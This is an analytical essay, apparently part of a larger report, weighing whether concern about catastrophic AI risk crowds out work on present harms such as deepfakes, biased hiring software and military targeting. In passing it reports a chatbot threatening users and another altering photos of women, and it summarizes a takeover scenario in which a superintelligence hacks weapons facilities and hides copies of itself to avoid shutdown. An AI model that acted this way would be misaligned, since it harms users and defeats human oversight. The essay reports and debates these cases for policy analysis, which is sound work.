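Legislators have limited time, so competition between the two agendas is more plausible in lawmaking than in philanthropy. Yet Congress has acted on deepfakes, a present harm. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House voted for it by 409 to 2.

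California provides a closer comparison, because one governor acted on both agendas within about two weeks. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. On October 13 he signed a bill that strengthened the legal claims of people who appear in deepfake pornography. The same day he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire workers. Unions backed SB 7, business groups opposed it, and Newsom objected that its restrictions were too broad.

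A critic could accurately say that California protected people from hypothetical disasters and left workers exposed to a real harm, but SB 53 does not seem to have been the reason. Employers fought the workers' bill for their own reasons, and would presumably have done so even if nobody had raised the risk of bioweapons. Concern about catastrophe also did not stop the deepfake bill. Sexual deepfakes have sympathetic victims and few defenders, while rules on hiring and firing affect almost every company in the state, and that difference explains the results better than distraction does.

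Counting the new laws on each side would not settle much either, because fraud and job discrimination were illegal long before anyone used AI for them. The age discrimination suit against Workday rests on a 1967 federal statute. But before 2025, no American state had a law about catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a new statute on that risk changes the law more than another statute on fraud does. The critics have a better complaint about enforcement. Few employers have published audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example. But nobody has shown that the city would have enforced the law more strictly if officials had heard less about extinction.

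### What researchers work on

The longest run of figures comes from conference papers. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used a language model to sort them by title and abstract. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Growth was fastest after 2023, and safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025.

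Ethics research grew from 318 papers in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and its share of all accepted papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, although Silva and Oduro describe safety as "overshadowing" ethics. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so new safety papers did not have to replace ethics papers. Papers focused on race, Silva and Oduro's particular concern, rose from 17 to 69 and made up 5 to 7% of ethics research throughout.

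The best sign that safety research is crowding out ethics research comes from the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, which publish almost all the safety papers. Ethics fell to 4.2% of papers at these conferences in 2025, compared with 6.4% for safety. A lasting decline would matter because these conferences have more prestige among AI engineers than the specialized ethics meetings. But ethics researchers had not shifted toward their own meetings, where they published 40% of their papers in the first three years and 32% in the next three.

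Most of the work that Silva and Oduro count as safety is not obviously about catastrophe. More than a third of the 2,182 safety papers are on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Most of the rest are on red-teaming or on alignment training, which tries to make models behave as people want. Only 28 papers deal mainly with the dangers that dominate official lists: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, two on controlling untrustworthy models and one on biological risk.

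This makes it hard to blame fear of catastrophe for the boom. Companies need red-teaming and alignment training to sell a chatbot that won't help a scammer or insult a customer. But many interpretability researchers hope eventually to catch a model that is deceiving people, even if their abstracts may not mention it. The count also leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts, so the count of 28 papers is a poor measure of how much work on catastrophic risk exists.

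The totals also depend on what counts as safety. Of the papers in both collections that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% in that category. Roytburg and Miller included robustness, for instance, which can mean making sure that a camera still recognizes a stop sign in the rain. Their wider definition makes the safety field larger in every year and probably makes its rise less dramatic.

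AI safety and AI ethics researchers are somewhat less connected through co-authorship than they would be by chance. Roytburg and Miller could link 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs within five co-author steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. That figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence on a few people is unrelated to the divide.

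Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,536 papers, about half from each field, on how much they addressed the other field's concerns. About 95% did not engage substantially with the other field, and only 32 were written to confront it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding, but very few researchers seem to pursue it in their papers.

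This kind of separation could mean that the two fields are growing side by side, each with its own staff, donors and meetings, without competing. It could also mean that they compete for the same officials' attention and the same public money without having to answer each other's arguments. Co-author networks and abstracts aren't enough to tell which is true, because they don't show who paid for the work or who read it.

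In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that governments put too much weight on speculative catastrophes at the Bletchley summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process, a parallel effort by rich democracies. They say this left a "visibility gap" between official discussion and harms that researchers had already documented. To help close it, the team, most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from biased outputs to environmental damage.

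Their review shows that plenty of research on present harms was available to governments in 2023. It does not measure the gap between that research and government agendas, since they did not systematically analyze the agendas of the Bletchley summit or the G7. For Bletchley they hardly needed to, because the British government had said openly that it was leaving discrimination and misinformation to other forums. They also say that the emphasis on catastrophe tended to draw attention away from social problems. Supporting that claim would take evidence that those other forums did less because of Bletchley, which a review of research papers cannot provide.

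### How to tell displacement from growth

Almost every figure so far shows both safety and ethics growing, with safety growing faster. Ethics might have grown faster still without the competition, so defenders of the official ranking go too far when they take these figures as proof that nothing was lost. Employers, police forces and welfare offices used far more AI in 2025 than in 2020, and one might have expected research on its victims to increase by more than it did. Critics are also wrong when they treat a smaller share as a loss. If one donor gives $1 billion to prevent pandemics, the share of philanthropy that goes to fair lending falls, but no borrower is worse off.

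Concern about catastrophe displaces work on present harms only if it leads someone to move limited attention or resources from that work to catastrophic risks. Public agencies are the best place to look for this, since they have fixed budgets and keep records. One obvious possible case is the UK institute's decision in 2025 to drop bias from its work. To establish displacement there, a critic would need to show that staff or money had previously gone to bias, that they then went to security, and that no other body took over the work on bias.

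Roytburg and Miller already have some of the data for broader tests. They know who published what in each year from 2020 to 2025, so they could count how many authors moved from ethics to safety after 2023 and how many moved the other way. Switching in one direction would be much better evidence than the fields' totals. The count would miss students who chose safety from the start, but researchers could ask them what they had turned down and whether they chose safety because of salaries or fear of catastrophe.

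To test for distraction in lawmaking, researchers could compare states that debated a frontier AI bill with similar states that did not, and check how bills on deepfakes and hiring software fared in the same session. If those bills failed more often in the states that debated a frontier bill, the distraction argument would gain support. If they passed more often, concern about one kind of harm would seem to help with the other, as Swoboda and colleagues suggest. Interviews with legislative staff could help establish whether anyone had traded one bill for another.

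Even if research clearly showed that concern about catastrophe draws resources from present harms, people would still disagree about how to rank the risks. Those who think an engineered pandemic is fairly likely will accept moving a few analysts from work on bias to biosecurity, but anyone who considers it a fantasy will resent losing even one. For this reason, Grunewald came to think that the argument about distraction was not very important, and that both sides would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

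## Who benefits from an emphasis on catastrophe

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Critics soon asked what these executives stood to gain, and have since given at least five answers. Some are accusations of bad faith against the companies, while others would hold even if every executive were sincere.

### Fear as advertising

The best-known answer is *Nature*'s editorial of June 2023, which called talk of an AI doomsday "a magician's sleight of hand" that hid the harm AI was already doing. The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments race to develop AI, and that this helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also complained that a few executives and technologists were dominating the policy debate. In *Big bang, low bar*,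 the philosopher Price (2024) criticizes the editorial for casting doubt on scientists' motives, and argues that so large a danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* suggested that fear also gave established companies an "opportunity", at a time when rivals could copy ChatGPT from published research. An established company might welcome regulation, since it can easily afford a license that costs millions and can keep startups out of the market. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models.

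These accounts predict opposite behavior, because companies use fear to avoid regulation in one and to get regulation that suits them in the other. A critic who accepts both can explain anything a company does, so the argument is testable only if critics specify which laws companies will support. Most plausibly, companies will accept low-cost requirements concerning future disasters and resist requirements concerning products they already sell.

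*Nature*'s charge also raises the question of whether industry signatories believed their own warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centers and handed everything over to governments. None of them did, but some may have expected the danger later, or thought a less careful rival would build the same systems anyway. The second belief is suspiciously convenient for someone who runs an AI company, although people can sincerely hold convenient beliefs. The danger could also be real even if a signatory was lying about being afraid.

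### What the companies lobbied for

In June 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. This fits the charge that companies call for regulation in public and weaken it in private. The later record is more mixed:

| Measure | Companies in favor | Companies against or seeking changes |
|---|---|---|
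| California's SB 1047, on catastrophic risk (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the *Financial Times* | Anthropic |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta refused to sign; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security |
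| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk (2025) | Anthropic | Technology trade groups opposed it; OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models (2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI, by the time the governor signed it | Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
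| Illinois's SB 3444, limiting developers' liability for catastrophes (proposed 2026) | OpenAI, according to *Wired* | Anthropic |

Most large AI companies would hardly have fought SB 1047 if they were using fear of catastrophe to obtain catastrophe laws. Meta and the investors behind Leading the Future have spent heavily to oppose state regulation of AI. The federal ban that some companies wanted, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, would have blocked most state rules written specifically for AI, whether they concerned bioweapons or hiring software. Supporting it therefore did not favor rules on catastrophe over rules on present harms.

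Anthropic fits the theory better. Its leaders warn of catastrophe and support laws against it, and complying with SB 53 cost the company little. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it and other frontier developers already followed. A law like that costs careful companies less than careless ones, so it may benefit Anthropic commercially and also be good policy. In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to a political group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation is consistent with either a commercial interest in favorable rules or a sincere belief in the need for safeguards.

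Two entries in the table support the critics more strongly. xAI accepted Europe's chapter on safety and security but called the copyright provisions an overreach, so it agreed to duties about catastrophe but rejected duties toward people whose work AI developers were already using. Five months later, its chatbot, Grok, was altering photographs of women to undress them. The Illinois bill, as *Wired* described it, would have protected a developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. This rule about catastrophe would have left victims with fewer legal rights.

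### A narrow meaning of "safe"

The second argument can hold even if everyone acts in good faith. In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, worries that harmful systems will pass as safe because governments and companies have defined safety too narrowly. He thinks they consider a system safe if nothing unexpected or visibly bad happens when people use it. Ordinary software testing and red-teaming may miss a hiring program that rejects women because of a pattern in its training data, since the program does what its buyer expects and the applicant never learns why she was rejected.

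He therefore wants openness about the code and training data, the objectives developers build into a system, and the reasons for each decision. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety results with the government, but sharing them would not have helped a rejected applicant.

This is a sound warning about labels. A model can pass tests for catastrophic risk and still be biased, and a buyer who hears that it is "safe" might reasonably assume that someone has checked it for bias. The argument has no bearing on whether the tests were worth doing, and it includes no evidence that anyone chose a narrow definition of safety in order to deceive. Deepak P. infers from big technology companies' enthusiasm for AI safety that it serves their interests. He thinks it gives them a "veneer" for profiteering.

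His main example of the damage is the EU's AI Act. The 2021 draft mostly used "safety" to mean the safety of people, whereas a December 2023 press release referred to ensuring that AI itself "is safe". He takes this as a sign that hidden harm to people was losing priority. But the same sentence included a promise that AI would respect fundamental rights, and the final law evidently still covered discrimination despite the change in wording, since it kept its duties for hiring and credit software and banned some kinds of predictive policing.

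### Ideology and corporate power

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the *Gender Shades* audit, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, offered a third explanation in 2024. They blame a group of beliefs they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but many of their members hope that technology will transform humanity and fear that it will end humanity. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, the values behind the race to build human-level AI are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and builders use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

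Anuja Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes the argument as follows. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the later movements grew out of it. Rich adherents paid for attempts to build a machine that can do everything. Nobody can properly test a machine with no defined purpose, so the attempts produce unsafe systems. The same people warn of an apocalypse, which lets their companies present themselves as guardians of humanity's future while workers and users come to harm.

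If this is right, the believers are sincere, which conflicts with the idea that they fake their fear to sell chatbots. There is some evidence of influence on governments. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding an organization that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices. An ideology can affect which risks people study when data are scarce.

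But the label is a poor guide to policy. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether it is informative, and Jaiswal's list of influential figures gives reason to doubt that it is. The list includes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute that called for a pause in AI development, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs the campaign against state AI laws. In an article that DAIR quotes, Torres argues that safety-minded effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but a legislator voting on a frontier AI bill will get opposite advice from the two men. The theory also doesn't explain why security agencies worry about cyberattacks, which they did long before effective altruism existed.

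In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) begin by arguing that governments should not rely on AI companies for ethical guidance, because the companies profit from AI and so have a conflict of interest. They define a conflict of interest as a situation in which a secondary interest tends to bias someone's judgment about a primary one. The companies' leaders need not be lying, since people can be biased without knowing it. In a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the same team says a better starting point for criticism is "the power consolidation of AI tech giants".

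Jecker went further in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, which reports her view that technology leaders know that fear of distant calamity can eclipse present harms. This claim about intent needs evidence that the paper does not supply. Her other explanation is more convincing. She points out that most people in the industry have no personal reason to fear that a sexist or ableist program will deny them a loan, so they may not think of it.

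Jecker and colleagues overstate how far industry controls the debate. They cite a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents to show that most came from the technology industry, but private companies had issued only 19 of them. They also conclude that governments should take existential risk seriously alongside other harms, so they are disputing who should lead the discussion. Starting from corporate power would help officials notice weak competition and workers with no way to appeal. But if they considered only corporate power, they might overlook criminals who download a free model and use it to attack a hospital.

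### Military AI

A government can also benefit from what its ranking leaves out. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, argue that officials' focus on CBRN weapons has hidden the use of AI in surveillance and targeting. They note that officials treat a model's knowledge of pathogens as a proliferation risk but give no comparable attention to the personal data in its training material, which could help an army or a hostile state find people. They recommend keeping personal data out of commercial models and separating military systems from those models.

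The British intelligence-based paper of October 2023 did exclude military uses, SB 53 exempts lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. Jurisdiction partly explains these gaps, since California can't regulate the Pentagon. Khlaaf and colleagues themselves leave open whether policymakers omitted targeting deliberately or by oversight. Some people who worry about catastrophe have also addressed military AI. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years.

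Their evidence in 2024 came mostly from three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which they say contributed to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these was a foundation model, their term for general-purpose AI. For foundation models, they relied mainly on sales pitches and proposals, such as one for using OpenAI's image generator to help Pentagon computers interpret battlefields. The danger from using general-purpose models in targeting was also partly speculative at the time.

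By 2026 the US military was using such a model in war. AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran, according to a *Washington Post* account quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). One strike hit a school and killed about 120 children. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Pentagon's targeting platform. In June, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir, which makes the platform, says there is no evidence that its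 software was at fault.

Khlaaf has cited Iran, along with Ukraine and Gaza, to argue that militaries rely on error-prone AI. In an August interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), she said that these systems chain together several flawed programs and that people tend to accept their recommendations without checking them. This could have happened at the school. But the old intelligence might have led to the same strike without AI, so the case can't yet count as a documented AI harm.

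A US strike in Iraq in February 2024 shows why such cases may stay unresolved. The US military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When Airwars, which records civilian casualties, investigated with *The Independent*, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that is true, no government can count the victims of AI targeting or compare them with those of any other risk.

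Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked instead at early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no sign that AI had reduced it. The United States loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, around the time the Pentagon launched its AI targeting project, so the increase may have had little to do with AI. The finding still counts against the promise that AI would make strikes more precise. In June, before these results appeared, rights groups used Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) to ask companies and governments to stop supplying AI for military "kill chains".

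In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organizations of using an arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify putting unreliable AI into defense. The accusation fits companies that sell to the Pentagon better than it fits campaigners who want AI development to slow down.

### When motive matters

Many people who warn of catastrophe have no obvious financial reason to. Brauner and Chan (2023) point out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 AI professors signed the extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the same month so that he could speak freely. Some funders do have a financial interest. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, both invested in Anthropic in 2021, so some nonprofits that warn about AI depend on people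 who have profited from AI. AI ethics researchers also have careers and grants at stake, though the sums are usually much smaller.

The source of a claim does not settle whether it is true. A company that sells locks has an interest in talking about burglary, but its customers can still check the crime figures. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models provide a similar check on claims about cyberattacks, because the institute has no model to sell.

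The critics' best answer is that officials often can't check for themselves. Several of the UK institute's senior researchers came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since few other places train people for the work. The institute could test OpenAI's models with their safeguards off only because the company cooperated. On biology, the public mostly relies on Anthropic to report which threshold its models have crossed. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and let others decide how much of it to accept. Under SB 53, developers do both, since they assess their own models against thresholds they set.

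A developer may exaggerate a model's hacking ability to impress customers and investors, or play it down to avoid restrictions. An official who knows only that the company has an interest therefore cannot tell which way to correct its claims. Outside testers can catch either error if they have enough access.

Selective disclosure is harder to correct because AI companies hold the records of what people ask their models to do and choose what to publish. A company looks vigilant when it reports catching foreign spies using its chatbot, but reporting how many customers used it to cheat pensioners would mostly be embarrassing. If companies publish more of the first kind of report, official rankings will tilt toward espionage even if every published report is accurate. Governments could reduce this bias by requiring developers to report fraud and sexual deepfakes on the same terms as cyberattacks.

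## The case for putting catastrophe first

Few researchers on catastrophic risk deny that AI is already hurting people. Their case for putting catastrophe first rests on how large the loss could be, how hard it would be to undo, and how few people were working to prevent it. Some add that present and catastrophic harms have the same causes, so governments need to choose between addressing one or the other less often than critics fear.

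### Expected loss

If an AI-assisted attack that would kill 1 million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year. If the chance is only 0.01%, the expected loss is 100. An existing harm that kills 1,000 people every year is a tenth as bad as the attack at the higher probability and ten times as bad at the lower one. The two rank equally at 0.1%, and forecasters cannot reliably tell officials whether the true probability is above or below that.

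Uncertainty can still favor putting the catastrophic risk first, though. If the official trusts two experts equally, and one says 1% and the other 0.01%, the average is 0.505% and the expected loss is 5,050 deaths. If the second expert had said zero, the expected loss would still be 5,000. Catastrophic-risk researchers can therefore win the argument about ranking even if half the experts remain unconvinced. A critic can reply that this makes the method easy to abuse, because a single alarming estimate is enough to push a risk to the top.

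Expected loss also measures the size of a problem, not how much a program would reduce it. If $100 million would cut the chance of the attack by a hundredth, it would save 100 lives a year on average, even at the higher probability. If the same money would prevent 30% of the deaths from the existing harm, it would save 300 lives a year. Most harms on the critics' list don't kill anyone, so comparing them with the attack requires someone to decide how many ruined families count as much as one death.

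Price makes a more careful argument that does not need an exact probability. His slogan is "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He illustrates this with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas in which the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms put up with many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is worse, and criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

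Price concludes that, for AI, the burden falls on those who want to set catastrophe aside, including experts, who should ask how likely they are to be wrong. He thinks the editors of *Nature* failed to do this in June 2023, when they dismissed warnings from leading computer scientists as "fearmongering" without assembling comparable expertise on the other side. He calls this "little short of reckless". That October, *Nature* printed a short item by Price and Connelly (2023), *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

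His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather would make the rocket seals unsafe. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated it at about 1 in 100. The case shows how badly an organization can judge a risk when it has a schedule to keep. But those engineers knew the part that failed, and nobody has comparable knowledge of an AI system that does not exist yet.

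Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very rough ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. It isn't clear what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. A limit of one disaster per 10 million years would be demanding, but one per 10 million conversations would be far too lax for a popular chatbot.

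The principle sets a bar for taking a risk seriously, not for putting it first, and Price wants governments to deal with short-term and long-term risks together. The bar is also low enough to include catastrophes that the critics propose. One appears in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that investigates automated decisions. In this scenario, rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity is left unable to deal with existential threats. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp suspect that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, neglect such long causal chains because short ones are easier to model, but they admit that this needs empirical research.

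Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic. Multiplying even a small probability by a practically infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present concern. They add that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. For example, a court may not jail an innocent man even if doing so would deter a thousand burglars.

The first objection applies to arguments about extinction and the distant future, but not to the calculation above, which counts 1 million people and none of their descendants. The point about rights is a good reason not to weaken discrimination law for the sake of biosecurity. It is less useful for dividing a budget, because the victims of a pandemic have a right to life too, and any split leaves somebody's rights less protected.

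In July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers compared the argument for putting catastrophe first to Pascal's wager, the idea that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they point out that an infinite loss times any probability above zero is still infinite. They say anyone who really accepted this about AI would want to outlaw the chips or bomb the data centers. Most AI researchers want neither, so at some level they must think extinction unlikely.

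Price considers a similar objection, that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed a big enough disaster. He grants that the objection is reasonable but says the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny". His case therefore depends on the probabilities after all. The comparison with Pascal is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but a million deaths is a finite loss, and at a low enough probability it ranks below other harms.

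Richards and colleagues also observe that society spends relatively little on stopping asteroids, since a large impact is unlikely. Still, NASA pays astronomers to look for dangerous asteroids, and in 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small one to see whether that would change its path. A modest, permanent program is close to what Richards and colleagues want for the risk of extinction from AI, since they accept some research on it but object to making it a global priority.

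### Harms that nobody can undo

People killed in a catastrophe cannot be compensated, whereas a bank can refund a fraud victim and Detroit could at least pay Robert Williams for his wrongful arrest. Critics can fairly answer that many present harms are also permanent for the person who suffers them. A man cannot get back the years he spent in prison, and a girl cannot make her classmates forget the fake nudes of her that they passed around.

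Society can rely less on learning from its first mistakes when the harm is a catastrophe. British banks became better at stopping impersonation scams over years in which real customers were defrauded. An engineered pandemic that killed a million people would also teach governments a great deal, but no one would accept that many deaths for the sake of the lesson. The extreme case is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything. Swoboda and colleagues write that with superintelligence "humanity likely gets only one chance to get the response right", which assumes that such a system would be hostile and impossible to stop.

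Defenses also take time. Brauner and Chan noted in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to broadly surpass human abilities within five to 20 years, and they thought even 20 years was short for building international institutions. The EU needed more than three years to get from the first draft of its AI Act to a law in force. Britain approved its first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally fast.

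Richards and colleagues are less worried because they think "we will know in advance" when extinction by AI is becoming a credible concern. They argue that a superintelligence would need people until machines ran the mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping, and that robotics advances much more slowly than software. This is a sensible reply to stories of a sudden takeover, but it does not apply to a small group that uses a model to grow a pathogen, because the group would not need an automated economy.

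AI's progress at cyberattacks has already shown how little warning governments can get. In April 2026, models beat the UK AI Security Institute's weakly defended test network, and by December they had beaten its hardest one. A legislature that started work on a bill in April would probably not have passed it by then.

But starting early can waste money if officials prepare for the wrong danger. Richards and colleagues warn that the unknowns multiply as forecasts reach further ahead, until planning around them becomes impractical. This is a much stronger argument against detailed rules for hypothetical systems than against spare hospital beds, stocks of masks and prompt software updates, which would help in many emergencies, including some unrelated to AI.

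The need to act early also applies to present harms. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in a passage that Price quotes, say that decisions people make about a technology now may heavily constrain their choices later. For example, a developer cannot recall a frontier model once strangers have downloaded it. Similarly, a welfare office that builds its procedures around an opaque scoring program may then find it can't manage without the program.

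### Who already has a regulator

Defenders of the official ranking also argue that other institutions already deal with present harms. Police forces investigate fraud and courts hear discrimination claims, but before 2023 hardly anyone in government was testing whether a chatbot could help make a pathogen. If 500 investigators already work on fraud, one more will not change much, while the first virologist to test a chatbot might find something nobody knew.

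Existing laws already covered some catastrophic misuse of AI. An international convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and breaking into computer networks was a crime long before language models. But governments had no one whose job was to check a model before its release. Most governments also have no one who checks hiring software before employers buy it, so in both areas the law has mainly applied after something went wrong.

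The law's record on AI discrimination is poor. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached its first settlement over automated hiring in 2023, when the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000. According to the commission, the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case began because a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth, which few applicants would think to do, and was offered an interview. Derek Mobley's suit against Workday took two years to reach the point where other applicants could join, and New York City's law on hiring software has produced few published audits.

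More police officers work on fraud than on other present harms, and its victims include banks, which are better funded. Yet most fraud may go unreported, so having a law and an agency is weak evidence that a harm is under control. Catastrophic misuse did need new institutions in 2023, and the division of labor between them and existing regulators was a good reason to build them. But it never justified assuming that those regulators could handle AI without bigger budgets. The argument is also weaker now that the new institutions have hired specialists such as virologists.

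A better argument for treating present harms and catastrophic risks differently holds however well the old laws work. Laws against fraud and discrimination deter people by punishing offenders and compensating victims. But punishment will not deter a terrorist who expects to die, and a small developer could not pay for a disaster that cost $10 billion. When punishment and compensation come too late, governments have more reason to check a product in advance. By the same reasoning, a hiring program also needs checking in advance if it turns people away without their knowledge, because those people will never sue.

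### Common causes

Brauner and Chan helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, as volunteers. In their article for *Time* they reject the choice between present harms and extinction, because "both problems share a common core". They name two root causes:

- Developers don't know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend. A program meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A far more capable system that pursued a slightly wrong goal might do much worse.
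- Competition and weak accountability reward haste. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. Brauner and Chan say the Dutch tax authority likewise turned to AI for the sake of efficiency.

The first cause does link biased software to loss of control, because in both cases people give a machine a measurable target that isn't quite what they want. But it does not explain misuse. A model that writes a scammer's messages or helps a terrorist grow a virus is doing what its user asked, and better ways to make AI follow its user's instructions might even help such people. The second cause covers more of both lists, but it is so general that it would also explain unsafe cars and bad mortgages.

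The Dutch example is weaker than it looks, since a perfectly designed risk model would have left the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place.

Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, meaningful human control over critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. They concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Human control may be the hardest of these proposals to get right. In a case involving Uber's drivers, a court called the company's human review "symbolic".

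### The checkpoints argument

Critics can use the idea of common causes to argue the opposite, that if present and future dangers share causes, governments could prevent catastrophe by dealing with the present dangers. Richards and colleagues argue roughly this. An AI that wanted to harm humanity would first have to take several steps, such as getting control of weapons or persuading people to build power plants for it. Teaching people to spot AI-written scams would also make them harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Keeping autonomous systems away from weapons of mass destruction would make countries safer whether or not anyone ever built a superintelligence.

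They also write that putting existential risk first may weaken the response to known harms, but that "the converse is not true". Some people who put catastrophe first think the opposite. They argue that a halt to frontier development would ease many present harms, whereas piecemeal fixes merely make it easier to keep building. Neither side has much evidence for its belief that addressing its own priority would also take care of the other's.

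Swoboda and colleagues assess the argument by separating checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They think the later ones are unlikely to work, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities and store copies of itself where nobody could switch them all off.

Much of the argument follows from its definition of superintelligence, and intelligence alone is not enough to build a factory. Still, the part about hacking sounds less far-fetched after the Zero Energy test and the Hugging Face incident than it did when it was published in January 2025.

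Swoboda and colleagues consider the earlier checkpoint, the decision not to build a dangerous system at all, more promising. It works only if people recognize the danger in time and agree to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, who still understand little of what happens inside their models. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

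A related argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so reducing those failings would be enough. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and offers no guidance on what to do. Learning which failings matter most requires studying the extreme scenarios.

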